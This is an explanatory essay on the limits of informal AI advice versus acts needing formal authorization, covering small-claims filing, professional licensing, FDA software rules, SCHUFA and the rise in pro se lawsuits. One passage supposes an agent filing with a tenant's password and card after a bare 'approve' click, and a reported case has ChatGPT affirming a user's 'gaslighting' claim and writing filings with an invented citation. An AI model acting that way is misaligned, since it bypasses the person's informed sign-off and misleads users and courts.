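# What Informal AI Use Can Reach and What Still Requires Formal Authorization

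## Advising a person and acting in the world

In informal use, a person asks an artificial intelligence (AI) system for advice or a draft, without anyone's approval, and then acts in their own name. An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also acts itself, in other software or in the world, for example by filing a document, moving money or unlocking a door. These actions usually depend on formal authorization, which is recognition by a state, an organization or a counterparty (the other side of a deal) that lets an act take effect. Examples include a licence, a valid signature, a login and a payment mandate.

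Advising a person and acting in the world have different limits. The value of advice depends on its quality and the recipient's ability to act on it. However capable an agent is, its court filing achieves nothing if the clerk rejects it. This difference will matter more as agents do more. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects them to become "consumers of law" that use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with people and with one another.

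### A tenant and a deposit

Suppose a tenant in California has moved out of an apartment and wants a $2,000 deposit back. According to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, the landlord has 21 days to return the full deposit, or what is left after deductions with an itemized list of them. The 21 days pass and nothing arrives. Tulare County Superior Court's *Small Claims* (2026) lists this kind of dispute first among the common types of case.

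An AI system can explain the 21-day rule, judge whether the claim is likely to succeed, and draft the letter demanding payment, since a plaintiff must demand payment, if possible, before suing. It can then draft the court form, SC-100, with the landlord's exact legal name, the reason for the debt, the dates and the calculation. The tenant needs no permission for any of this. If the landlord pays on receiving the letter, the dispute ends with almost no need for formal authorization. The AI can also help more than the court's own staff can. Staff at the self-help centre in Tulare County explain how to complete a form, but they cannot complete it for the tenant, give legal advice or represent anyone.

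If the landlord does not pay, the tenant has to act, in steps that Contra Costa County Superior Court's *Small Claims Packet* (2026) sets out. The tenant signs the form, declaring under penalty of perjury that its contents are true and correct. The tenant files it and pays $50, the fee for a claim of this size. Another person, at least 18 and not a party to the case, delivers the papers to the landlord and signs a proof of service. Then the tenant must appear at the hearing. A lawyer may advise the tenant beforehand but may not represent either side at the trial, so a human lawyer ends up roughly where the AI system does, free to prepare the case and unable to present it. (England and Wales are looser. Under the British government's guide *Make a court claim for money*, a claimant can hire a lawyer for the hearing or ask someone else to speak, though that may need the court's permission.)

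By signing, the tenant becomes the accountable human, meaning the identifiable person others can sue, discipline or punish for the act. If the AI system got the law wrong, the tenant loses the case, and in California a small-claims plaintiff who loses cannot appeal. If any statements on the form are false, the tenant has sworn to them.

California's rules also make it hard to turn good advice into large numbers of claims. One person may file no more than two small claims above $2,500 in a calendar year. With narrow exceptions, a buyer of someone else's claim cannot sue on it in small claims court. A company with an excellent deposit-recovery system therefore could not buy ten thousand tenants' claims and file them there itself, because each tenant would have to sign and appear.

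### Five forms of authorization

Formal authorization comes in five main forms, and different people grant them.

| Form | Who grants it | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The signer, under legal rules on who can sign and how | The declaration on form SC-100 |
| Credential (a password, key, token or certificate that a computer system accepts as proof of who is acting and what they may do) | The operator of the system | The login for the court's filing site |
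| Licence | A state, or a professional body with the state's backing | None for the tenant |
| Payment | The account holder, then the bank or card company | The $50 filing fee |
| Physical access | Whoever controls the place or object | Entry to the courtroom |

Signatures are unusual here because nobody issues them. The law recognizes an adult's signature without an application, whereas a bank, a website or a licensing board can reject an applicant or revoke an account or license it has granted.

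Several of these requirements have substitutes. A tenant who cannot log in can mail the form or leave it in the red drop box outside the courthouse. One who cannot afford the fee can ask the court to waive it, and in England and Wales the online service accepts either a payment card or a "help with fees" reference number. Attendance is also somewhat flexible, since the Contra Costa court points parties to information on appearing remotely. The packet gives no substitute for the plaintiff's signature.

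Official instructions do not always agree on what authorization an act needs. The statewide information sheet in Contra Costa County's packet lets a party bring an interpreter to trial only if the court has approved that person as certified, registered or provisionally qualified. The county's own instructions, in the same packet, allow any adult to interpret who is not a witness or an attorney.

### Three kinds of barrier

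Without the right authorization an act can fail for a technical reason, a legal one, or because the other side will not go along.

A technical barrier is a computer system's refusal to proceed. A very small example is the question on the feedback form of California Courts' *Landlords and tenants* page that tests whether the visitor is human. Such barriers work immediately and on every attempt, with no official involved, but they test only what their designers built them to test. A page that checks only a password cannot identify who typed it, so an agent with the tenant's password gets in as easily as the tenant does.

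Legal barriers mostly work by attaching consequences to an act rather than preventing it. One consequence is a penalty, which depends on someone noticing the act and choosing to pursue it. That is least likely when the acts are small, private and numerous. The law may instead treat the act as void, which requires no prosecutor, but the person may not find out until late in the process. For example, a tenant can believe for weeks that the landlord has been properly served, then learn at trial that the court may be unable to make any order without a filed proof of service.

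The counterparty barrier arises when someone whose cooperation is needed refuses, even though the act is lawful and the software works. A bank declines to open the account, an insurer declines to cover the work, or a buyer wants to deal with a person. Similarly, if a tenant pays the court $15 to serve a claim on a landlord by certified mail and the landlord does not sign for the letter, the service fails. Contra Costa County Superior Court warns that service by certified mail often fails. The tenant then has to arrange personal service, so the landlord's refusal does little more than delay the claim.

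A refusal is harder to get around when there are fewer other parties to turn to. A person turned away by one bank can try another, but the tenant can recover the deposit only from the landlord who holds it, and so needs the state's help if that landlord refuses. Even that help is limited, since Tulare County Superior Court reminds plaintiffs that it will not collect a judgment for them.

Voidness is probably the hardest of these obstacles for an AI agent. A borrowed password can get past a technical barrier, lax enforcement can make a penalty ineffective, and a lower price may persuade a reluctant buyer. But an agent can't make a void act valid, however skilled it is. Somebody with the power to perform the act has to do it properly, or a legislature has to change the rule. A void act can still work in practice for as long as nobody contests it.

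### Permission and the power to bind

"Not allowed" can mean that someone lacks permission to act or that they lack the power to make the act legally binding. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated these two meanings a century ago. In the account of his scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*, a privilege concerns what someone *may* do, and a power concerns what someone *can* do to change legal rights and duties.

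Under section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code, a person who diagnoses an illness without the required certificate or other legal authority commits an offence. The penalties can include a fine of up to $10,000 or imprisonment. Whether the diagnosis is medically correct doesn't depend on that authority, and the patient can act on it the same day.

In England and Wales, section 52 of the Law of Property Act 1925 provides that a conveyance of land does not pass a legal estate unless it is made by deed, with some exceptions such as certain leases. Under the Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989, an individual's deed is valid only if that person signs it before a witness who attests the signature, and delivers it. Someone else may sign at the person's direction, but only in the person's presence and before two witnesses. Omitting the signature is not a crime, but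 the buyer does not get legal title to the house.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that a result like this is part of the rule itself rather than a punishment for breaking it. His example was a will that lacks its two witnesses. A criminal law against assault would still set an intelligible standard without its penalty, but the rule about witnesses would no longer be a rule if a will without them were valid, because it only sets the conditions for a valid will. Hart compared this to scoring in a game, where a shot that misses the posts does not count but the player is not punished.

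A person can also have the legal power to do something without having permission to do it. Under an old English doctrine called market overt, a thief could pass good title to stolen goods, though nobody would say he had a right to do so. In Hart's example, a court order outside the judge's jurisdiction binds the parties until a higher court quashes it. So an AI agent's act may take legal effect even when the agent exceeds its authority, and people may be left to argue over who pays for it.

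When the law withholds only permission, a more capable AI system puts the rule under more strain, because the system can give a useful diagnosis and only enforcement stops people from using it. Greater capability makes no such difference when the law withholds power, so a program that drafts flawless deeds still can't give them legal effect. Some legislators want to write this limit into statute. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* reports that bills to deny AI systems legal status have appeared in 12 US states since 2022. The article opposes them as premature, partly because some scholars think legal status could help hold sophisticated systems accountable for harm.

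### Rinehart's five requirements

In August 2026 the policy analyst Will Rinehart sorted the legal rules that call for a human into five types. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, was replying to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had imagined a fairer world in which everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. Rinehart's objection was that raw intelligence is often not what is scarce, because institutions deal only with recognized humans. The five types are:

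- Who may act. Some activities are open only to licence holders, and around a fifth of jobs need a licence.
- Who must be present. US freight trains need a crew of two, while European countries have gone down to one. Rhode Island grocery stores need one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts.
- Who decides. Software may recommend, but only a human can issue the decision that counts, as when a doctor makes the final diagnosis. Seven states passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in insurance coverage or reimbursement decisions.
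- Who controls the machine. Commercial aircraft carry a pilot and a copilot even when automation does most of the flying.
- Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers certify regulatory filings, and broker-dealers supervise trading algorithms.

Rinehart regards licensing as the strongest form of exclusion, since a machine cannot qualify by itself. That is fair for services to other people, but it fits Zuckerberg's example less well than Rinehart supposes. Rinehart asks what good the superintelligent lawyer is "when a human lawyer has to file your motion in court", but the tenant files without a lawyer, and a lawyer could not appear at a small-claims trial in California. The law still requires a human there, and the tenant, who needs no licence, meets that requirement.

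These requirements also take very different amounts of human time. A two-person crew takes two people's shifts however good the automation gets. A certification takes as much time as the officer gives it, which could be an hour or ten seconds, although officers who mean to check what they sign can review only so much. A rule about responsibility may therefore slow AI far less than a rule about presence, even though it sounds more serious. All five requirements are legal barriers, so the list excludes websites that block automated visitors and insurers that decline the risk.

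### When a person only clicks "approve"

Ezel's *SC-100* page advertises an AI product for the tenant's exact situation. The user describes the dispute, and the software fills in the form. The informal use ends there, and the vendor tells the user to "Print, sign in pen, file yourself."

Suppose an agent goes further. It reads the tenant's lease and email, concludes the claim is worth bringing, and fills out the form. It then logs in to the filing site with the tenant's password, enters the card number, and shows the tenant one button marked "approve". When the tenant clicks it, that click is a sign-off, a person's approval that puts work prepared by others or by AI into effect.

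Formally, little has changed, because a named human approved the filing and answers for it. But the form includes a declaration that everything on it is true and correct, and a tenant who has not read the form cannot properly declare that. The agent also used a credential and a payment card. Whether the site's operator and the card company accept that is a separate question from whether the approval counts as a signature, so a valid claim could be on file even though filing it breached the website's terms. The tenant must still attend a hearing, which in Tulare County takes place 30 to 70 days after filing, and explain to a judicial officer, without a lawyer to speak for them, a claim that the agent wrote.

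## Acts the law reserves to licensed people, and when advice counts as one

The tenant in California didn't need permission to ask an AI system about a deposit, but the company behind the system may have needed permission to answer, because many American states reserve legal advice itself to lawyers. A reserved act is one that the law allows only licensed or appointed people to perform. Such acts make up a small part of the work in some professions and nearly all of it in others.

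### A short list and a broad definition

England and Wales have a short list. Section 12 of the *Legal Services Act 2007* names six reserved activities, which the body overseeing the regulators of lawyers explains in the Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities*:

- appearing before a court and examining witnesses
- conducting litigation, which includes starting a case and defending one
- preparing certain legal instruments, chiefly for transfers of land
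- preparing the papers that support or oppose a grant of probate
- notarial work
- administering oaths

Anyone may do legal work that is not reserved, including giving legal advice for money and drafting a stranger's will, which falls outside the definition of a reserved instrument. Parties to a case need no authorization to conduct it themselves. It is a crime to carry on a reserved activity without being entitled to, or to wilfully pretend to be a barrister. A company can therefore sell AI legal advice in London without a lawyer's licence, provided it does not carry on reserved activities or misdescribe itself.

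American definitions of practising law are much broader. The Illinois Supreme Court's definition, which Nippon Life (2026) quoted in a complaint against OpenAI, covers legal instruments of all kinds and "all advice to clients". In New York, practising law includes giving advice and opinions to particular clients. Doing such work without a licence is unauthorized practice.

The United States once restricted legal practice less than England does now. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and that Indiana gave the same right to every voter in 1851. States that did restrict practice were concerned first with representation in court. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), for example, the Illinois Supreme Court refused to recognize a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it.

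The rules on advice came later, and lawyers campaigned for them. Berry and Greenberg (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Cato Institute in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants and Reversal*, trace them to the organized bar, which set up a national committee on unauthorized practice in 1930. Most of the brief's history of the rules comes from a 1998 paper that Cato, a libertarian think tank, published itself. But the brief also quotes the Stanford legal scholar Deborah Rhode, who wrote that historians generally reject the bar's claim that the public demanded the rules.

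### Prescriptions, seals, audits and notaries

Outside law, the act that needs a licence often comes at the end of a much longer job.

| Act | Who may perform it in the United States | Work that others may do |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing a drug | A practitioner whom state law licenses to do so | Explaining what a drug does and its known risks |
| Sealing engineering plans | A licensed engineer who prepared the plans or took charge of them | Calculations and drawings for that engineer |
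| Giving an audit opinion on a listed company | An accounting firm registered with the federal audit regulator | Bookkeeping and preparing the accounts |
| Notarizing a signature | A notary whom the state has appointed | Writing the document, and signing it |

A pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on a licensed practitioner's prescription, so a patient whose AI system has picked the right antibiotic still needs a practitioner to prescribe it. Utah, however, has begun pilots that let AI renew some prescriptions. California generally requires an engineer's seal on civil engineering plans, but exempts wood-framed single-family houses of up to two storeys.

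An audit opinion has value because the firm giving it is independent of the company and accountable for the opinion. A company cannot give an independent opinion on its own accounts, even if its software has found every error in them. A notary has a narrower role, which is usually to check who the signer is and that they are signing willingly, without judging whether the document is accurate or wise. AI can therefore write the whole document without replacing either of the notary's checks.

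Under these rules, unlicensed people or machines can do much of the work, as long as a professional takes final responsibility for it and meets the required duties of supervision. The broad American definition of legal practice allows less, because it also reserves giving legal advice to licensed people.

### How many workers hold a licence

About 35 million people in the United States, or 21.6% of those employed, held a government licence to work in an occupation in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians, 59.8% in legal occupations and 48.3% in education. It was 19.1% in architecture and engineering, where most people evidently never seal a plan. The share was 8.9% in office and administrative support and 6.4% in computer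 and mathematical occupations.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that wants less licensing, gives a higher figure than the official survey. It reports that 25% of workers needed a licence by 2020, up from 5% in 1960. But the official figure should be the larger of the two, because the survey counts everyone who holds a licence, including people whose present job doesn't require one. The official figure is safer to use for the present, though it doesn't show the long-term rise.

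Neither figure measures how much work the law reserves. A licensed nurse spends part of each shift on records that a clerk could keep, while an unlicensed paralegal may spend all day on documents that only a lawyer can file for a client. A fifth of workers hold licences, but reserved acts could take up far less than a fifth of working hours. Licences could also matter more than the headcount suggests, because unlicensed colleagues' work may depend on those acts.

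### Legal information and legal advice

American courts separate legal information, which anyone may give, from legal advice, which usually requires a licence. Anyone in New York can publish a guide to debt collection, but telling a particular debtor which defence to raise is practising law. In 2002 a court in Nassau County held that a paralegal had practised law by using independent judgment to help a client fill out a form without a lawyer's supervision.

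The nonprofit Upsolve has spent years challenging that line, and the Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Debt-collection cases make up about a quarter of the suits in New York's state courts, and defendants lose 70 to 90% of them by default because they never appear. New York offers defendants a one-page tick-box form, but its options include defences such as laches (the creditor waited unreasonably long) and unconscionability. Upsolve wanted to train volunteers, including a pastor in the South Bronx, to ask debtors simple questions and advise them whether to respond and which boxes to tick. The volunteers would not charge, file documents or appear in court. Both sides agreed that this would still be unauthorized practice, but they disagreed about whether the Constitution's protection of free speech overrides the rule.

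In 2022, a district judge thought New York's rule probably violated the First Amendment and barred the state from enforcing it against Upsolve. The appeals court lifted that order in September 2025. It agreed that New York was regulating speech, since the statutes apply only once an adviser communicates the advice. But the court considered the rule content-neutral because it applied equally to people advising creditors and people advising debtors. A content-neutral rule faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to advance an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

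The district court then dismissed the case on March 5, 2026. The Institute for Justice, the law firm representing Upsolve, objects in *Nonprofit Working to Help New Yorkers Fight Debt Collection Lawsuits* (2026) that under this ruling no evidence could show that such a licensing law suppresses too much speech. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, the Supreme Court declined to review the earlier ruling, and the case is back before the Second Circuit, which has not yet decided it.

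A chatbot that asks a debtor the same questions as Upsolve's volunteers and recommends ticking the same boxes gives the same help. It is hard to compare to a published guide because its answer depends on one person's facts. The debtor commits no offence by asking. If New York's rule applies to chatbots at all, it applies to the companies that run them.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

That possibility is now before a federal court in Chicago. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024 and signed away any further claims. A year later Dela Torre asked to reopen the matter, and the lawyer who had handled the settlement explained that the release prevented this. According to Kalish's account of the insurer's allegations, Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether it showed "gaslighting",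 and the response was that it did. Dela Torre then dismissed the lawyers and made more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, all written by ChatGPT and including an invented citation.

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 for interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the court's process and practising law without a licence. It is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, a Legal.io article. According to the complaint, OpenAI's terms allowed using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice until October 2025, when the company changed them to forbid it.

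In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). It also argues that a program which predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent required for interference and abuse of process. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the product and is responsible for it. The insurer has also submitted as evidence OpenAI's description of its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, from a report on a 2026 hacking incident.

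Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent, since it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice. That objection seems too quick, because a textbook can widen access to justice without intending anything. Intent also matters mainly to the claims about the settlement and the court's process. The licensing claim raises the separate question of whether a company "practises" law when its software advises a customer. In Kalish's view, a friend who had given Dela Torre the same advice would plainly have broken Illinois law. Dela Torre, as a pro se litigant (someone who conducts a court case without a lawyer), was free to write all of those filings.

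The case was still pending in October 2026. Nippon Life relied on an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals, rather than the state's later 1917 statute, which bans corporations from providing legal services and seems to be the natural fit. Another plaintiff could sue under the 1917 statute, so a win for OpenAI might settle less than it appears to.

### When medical software becomes a device

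American medicine has a second gate, which concerns the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month, a function escapes only if it meets all four of these conditions:

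1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a device that takes measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

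A single blood-pressure reading at a clinic visit generally does not count as a "pattern", but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor do. An ordinary photograph counts as a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a program that assesses a rash from a phone picture fails the first condition.

Software that advises patients cannot meet the third condition, however good it is, because the FDA counts only people with a licence, registration or certification as health care professionals. A program that fails the test is a device only if it also has a medical purpose, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements against some low-risk products. Much therefore depends on what the maker says the product is for. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, and markets it as a non-diagnostic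 tool. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, argues that such disclaimers are not enough to escape regulation.

Lawyers read the new guidance as a modest change. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* notes a more relaxed reading of the third condition, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation. Makers can also seek FDA clearance. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the company UpDoc received clearance for what it describes as the first medical-device software with patient-facing large language models. The FDA (2026) has since asked for comments by October 19 on how it should regulate devices built on generative AI.

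These requirements all apply to the maker. A patient needs no clearance to ask a general chatbot about a blood test or to follow its answer.

### Personal advice about investments

Financial law also distinguishes general from personal advice. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, people paid to advise others about securities must usually register. The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation".

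The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory company after his criminal convictions, but he kept publishing investment newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the newsletters came within the exclusion because they offered genuine commentary to the public at large, did not appear in response to particular market events, and, above all, were impersonal. Lowe was not managing anyone's money or tailoring advice to any subscriber's needs. Because the majority decided the case on the wording of the Act, it did not reach the free-speech question.

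An AI system that writes one market report for all its readers looks much like Lowe's newsletter. If it asks a user's age, debts and savings and then recommends selling a particular fund, its advice is harder to call impersonal. This personalization makes the AI more useful than a newsletter but weakens the case for applying the exclusion. Whether it needs registration also depends on who receives compensation and for what.

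### When following the advice makes it the decision

The tests in law and finance concern how the advice was made, but the EU's Court of Justice has also considered how far the recipient relies on it. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. European data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions.

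The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost every instance. The judges also thought that counting only the bank's step would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had reached the score.

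On this reasoning, if a loan officer approves whatever the AI recommends, the officer's presence does not exempt the AI's output from the rule, and the company that produced the output may have made the decision. The FDA's fourth condition addresses a similar concern, but it depends on how the maker intends a professional to rely on the software, while the European court looked at what the recipient does. Neither test sets a percentage, so it is unclear whether an officer who departs from the score one time in twenty is still drawing strongly on it.

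The *SCHUFA* ruling has less reach when people follow AI in their own affairs. A tenant who always does what a chatbot recommends is using advice, which European law does not forbid. The right in *SCHUFA* protects people from automated decisions that affect them, such as a lender's refusal. The tenant is still accountable for the decision, even if the judgment behind it came from the chatbot.

### A map that counts as surveying

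Producing an output can also be a reserved act, even when nobody gives advice. Rinehart cites a federal court in North Carolina that upheld the state's restrictions on drone operators, reasoning that their maps and models amounted to unlicensed surveying. The operator in that case, Michael Jones, had offered customers aerial maps and three-dimensional models that software made from drone photographs. The state's surveying board warned him in 2019 to stop, although his company stated on its website that the maps were no substitute for a licensed surveyor's. A federal appeals court upheld the restriction in 2024.

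Photographing the same land from the same drone would have been lawful, but turning the pictures into maps with measurements and locations was a reserved act. This is a problem for AI developers because, if the law defines a reserved act by its product, automating the work or adding an honest disclaimer doesn't take the product outside the definition.

### State limits on AI therapists and false titles

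Some legislatures have passed or proposed rules specifically for AI, restricting either the services it provides or how it is presented. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists can still use it for administrative and supporting work, and violations can cost up to $10,000 each. Utah passed a lighter rule the same year that allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids AI products from using terms that imply their health advice comes from a licensed person. When Nippon Life sued OpenAI, New York legislators were advancing a bill that targets chatbots posing as licensed professionals and would let affected users sue.

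A chatbot that describes itself accurately can comply with California's law without changing its advice, but in Illinois it would have to stop offering therapy. State officials have also begun to use existing laws. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general brought an enforcement action against a major companion chatbot provider, partly over mental-health help for minors. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* calls it the first such action against a major provider.

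### Professional duties without a professional licence

*Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, published by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, describes an opinion piece that argues for treating personal AI advice like professional advice, because a system that assesses someone's circumstances and recommends an action does more than provide information. Chatbot users get few of the training standards, disciplinary processes and duties of care that protect clients of human professionals. The opinion piece's author would require the organizations that develop and deploy algorithms to test for accuracy, keep records, identify conflicts of interest, provide human oversight and pay for foreseeable harm, but would not license the algorithms themselves.

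Some evidence of the gap exists even where anyone may give legal advice. Research in the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* found that England and Wales have almost no standards written for consumer legal AI, and that 58% of the standards that might apply are non-binding guidance with no enforcement. In a survey of 1,000 adults, people would not trade away five protections, including redress for harm. Richard Orpin, the Board's chief executive, wants minimum standards that companies could adopt voluntarily and thinks regulating everything would be counterproductive, according to Legal Futures' *Case for review of reserved activities is growing, says new LSB chief*.

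One objection to these laws is that they restrict free speech. Berry and Greenberg argue that speech keeps its constitutional protection even when it is individualized and the speaker has no licence, citing *Chiles v. Salazar*, a 2026 Supreme Court ruling. Appeals courts disagree on how to treat such laws. One sided with a veterinarian whom Texas had punished for advising pet owners remotely, while the Second Circuit applied more lenient scrutiny to New York's law reserving legal practice to lawyers. These cases involve human speakers, and whether a chatbot's output deserves the same protection is a separate question.

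A more practical objection concerns access. About 32% of adults with a legal problem in England and Wales get no professional help, and most of New York's debt defendants do not answer the claim. Without imperfect AI advice, these people would often get none. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) makes a similar case in medicine, where people already upload their lab results to ChatGPT.

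This is a strong argument against reserving advice to licence holders, but a weaker one against imposing duties on the companies. The two camps disagree less about those duties than their rhetoric suggests. Even Berry and Greenberg would have New York rely on disclaimers and on suits for fraud, negligence and breach of duty. The camps still disagree about how much a company should have to do before anyone is hurt. Testing and record-keeping cost money, and could push out a free service such as Upsolve's more easily than OpenAI's.

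Both camps also write mostly about the person taking the advice. Nippon Life did not choose ChatGPT as anyone's adviser, but it still had to answer the filings. Such costs to opponents are a reason for some liability even if every user is happy with the service.

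## Representing oneself in court with AI

Graciela Dela Torre was allowed to make more than 60 court filings with ChatGPT because licensing laws require a license only to represent other people, and she was representing herself. Licensing is meant to protect clients from incompetent or dishonest lawyers. People who argue their own cases have no clients, and much of the harm from their mistakes falls on them. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) traces the right to represent oneself in American federal courts to the Judiciary Act of 1789, which predates the Bill of Rights.

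Self-representation is therefore the clearest way around the requirement for a lawyer's licence. An AI system can supply the research, strategy and text, and once the party signs, the court has to deal with the filing even if no lawyer has read it. But signing carries duties, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that in New York these bind every party as well as lawyers. If a judge there adopts the state's model rule on AI, a pro se litigant must review and certify AI-assisted text as an attorney would.

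The right to represent oneself covers only a person's own case. A company cannot appear in person, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993) that a corporation needs a licensed lawyer in federal court. The owner of a one-person company can therefore sue without a lawyer over their own injury but not over the company's unpaid invoice. Some small-claims courts let companies appear without a lawyer. In California, for example, a corporate landlord can send an employee to the tenant's hearing.

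Being a relative rarely gives someone without a law licence the right to argue another person's case. Most federal appeals courts do not let such a parent conduct a child's lawsuit, although the Fifth Circuit left open the possibility in some cases in 2023, and parents can sue over their own rights. A daughter who has prepared her father's whole case with AI still cannot argue it for him, and a power of attorney generally doesn't change that.

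Because of these limits, AI can increase the number of pro se suits only by bringing new people to court or by helping the same people sue more often. Shah and Levy's preliminary check of litigants' surnames suggests that new people account for most of the recent growth.

### The rise in federal cases

Shah and Levy, doctoral students at MIT and the University of Southern California, used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026. They left out prisoners' suits and mass litigation, and matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, the lines in a court's log that record each filing, order or hearing.

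For almost two decades, pro se cases made up about 11% of the total. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before fiscal 2023 to 41,490 in fiscal 2025. The growth came from pro se plaintiffs, whose suits roughly doubled from 19,705 a year to 39,167. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell slightly. Cases with lawyers on both sides held steady, so there is little sign that people are dropping their lawyers in large numbers.

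The increase came in the kinds of cases where people already often represented themselves, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. It barely appeared in patent, insurance and product-liability cases. Drafting is a larger share of the work in the simpler types of cases, and the federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for many of them. In all but six states, pro se filings in fiscal 2025 exceeded the highest annual count before AI.

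Vermont is the extreme case. Its federal court received about 45 pro se suits a year before 2022 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024, nearly all from immigration applicants asking a judge to order the government to decide their delayed applications. Online guides explained how to file, and one Reddit post advised drafting the petition with Microsoft Copilot, paying a lawyer $150 to polish it, and filing in Vermont, where the court is small and fast. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) also describes the post, which dates from December 2024, after fiscal 2024 had ended, and so records a practice already under way. Leaving Vermont out lowers the national pro se share by less than half a percentage point.

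Pro se cases also generate more paperwork. In the second quarter of 2025, each court logged 158% more entries from the first 180 days of pro se cases than it did on average before AI. This figure includes the rise in the number of cases, although 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* treats it as extra work on top of that rise. Entries per pro se case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, which may mean that lawyers are drafting more with AI too.

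When people represent themselves with AI, their opponents pay some of the cost. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), a defence lawyer says an employment claim costs 10% to 15% more to defend when the plaintiff has no lawyer, because such plaintiffs demand larger settlements and file more motions. Another lawyer describes getting replies to filings within an hour.

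### Correcting for unfinished cases

Recent cases are hard to compare with old ones because many of the recent ones have not ended. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen. Cases filed long ago have all finished, and their average length is a year. Of the cases filed nine months before the data end, only the six-month ones have finished, so the courts seem to have become twice as fast.

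Shah and Levy deal with this by fixing a window, usually 180 days. They drop every case filed less than 180 days before the end of their data, so that each remaining case has had the same time to finish. They then calculate

share resolved = (cases with R ≥ 180 and T ≤ 180) ÷ (cases with R ≥ 180)

where R is the number of days between filing and the end of the data, and T is the number of days the case lasted. On this measure, pro se cases end about as quickly as they did before the pandemic.

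A case that reaches trial usually takes much longer than six months, so a 180-day window captures early dismissals and settlements well but misses nearly all late victories. A longer window would capture more victories but exclude the newest cases, in which AI use is most common.

### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy can compare the years after ChatGPT's release only with the years before it. Everyone with an internet connection gained access to each new model at once, so there was no comparable group without it. They therefore do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

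They also checked the filings themselves for AI-generated text by running 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true share for early 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The sample includes lawyers' complaints and under-represents pro se ones, so the share among pro se litigants may well be higher.

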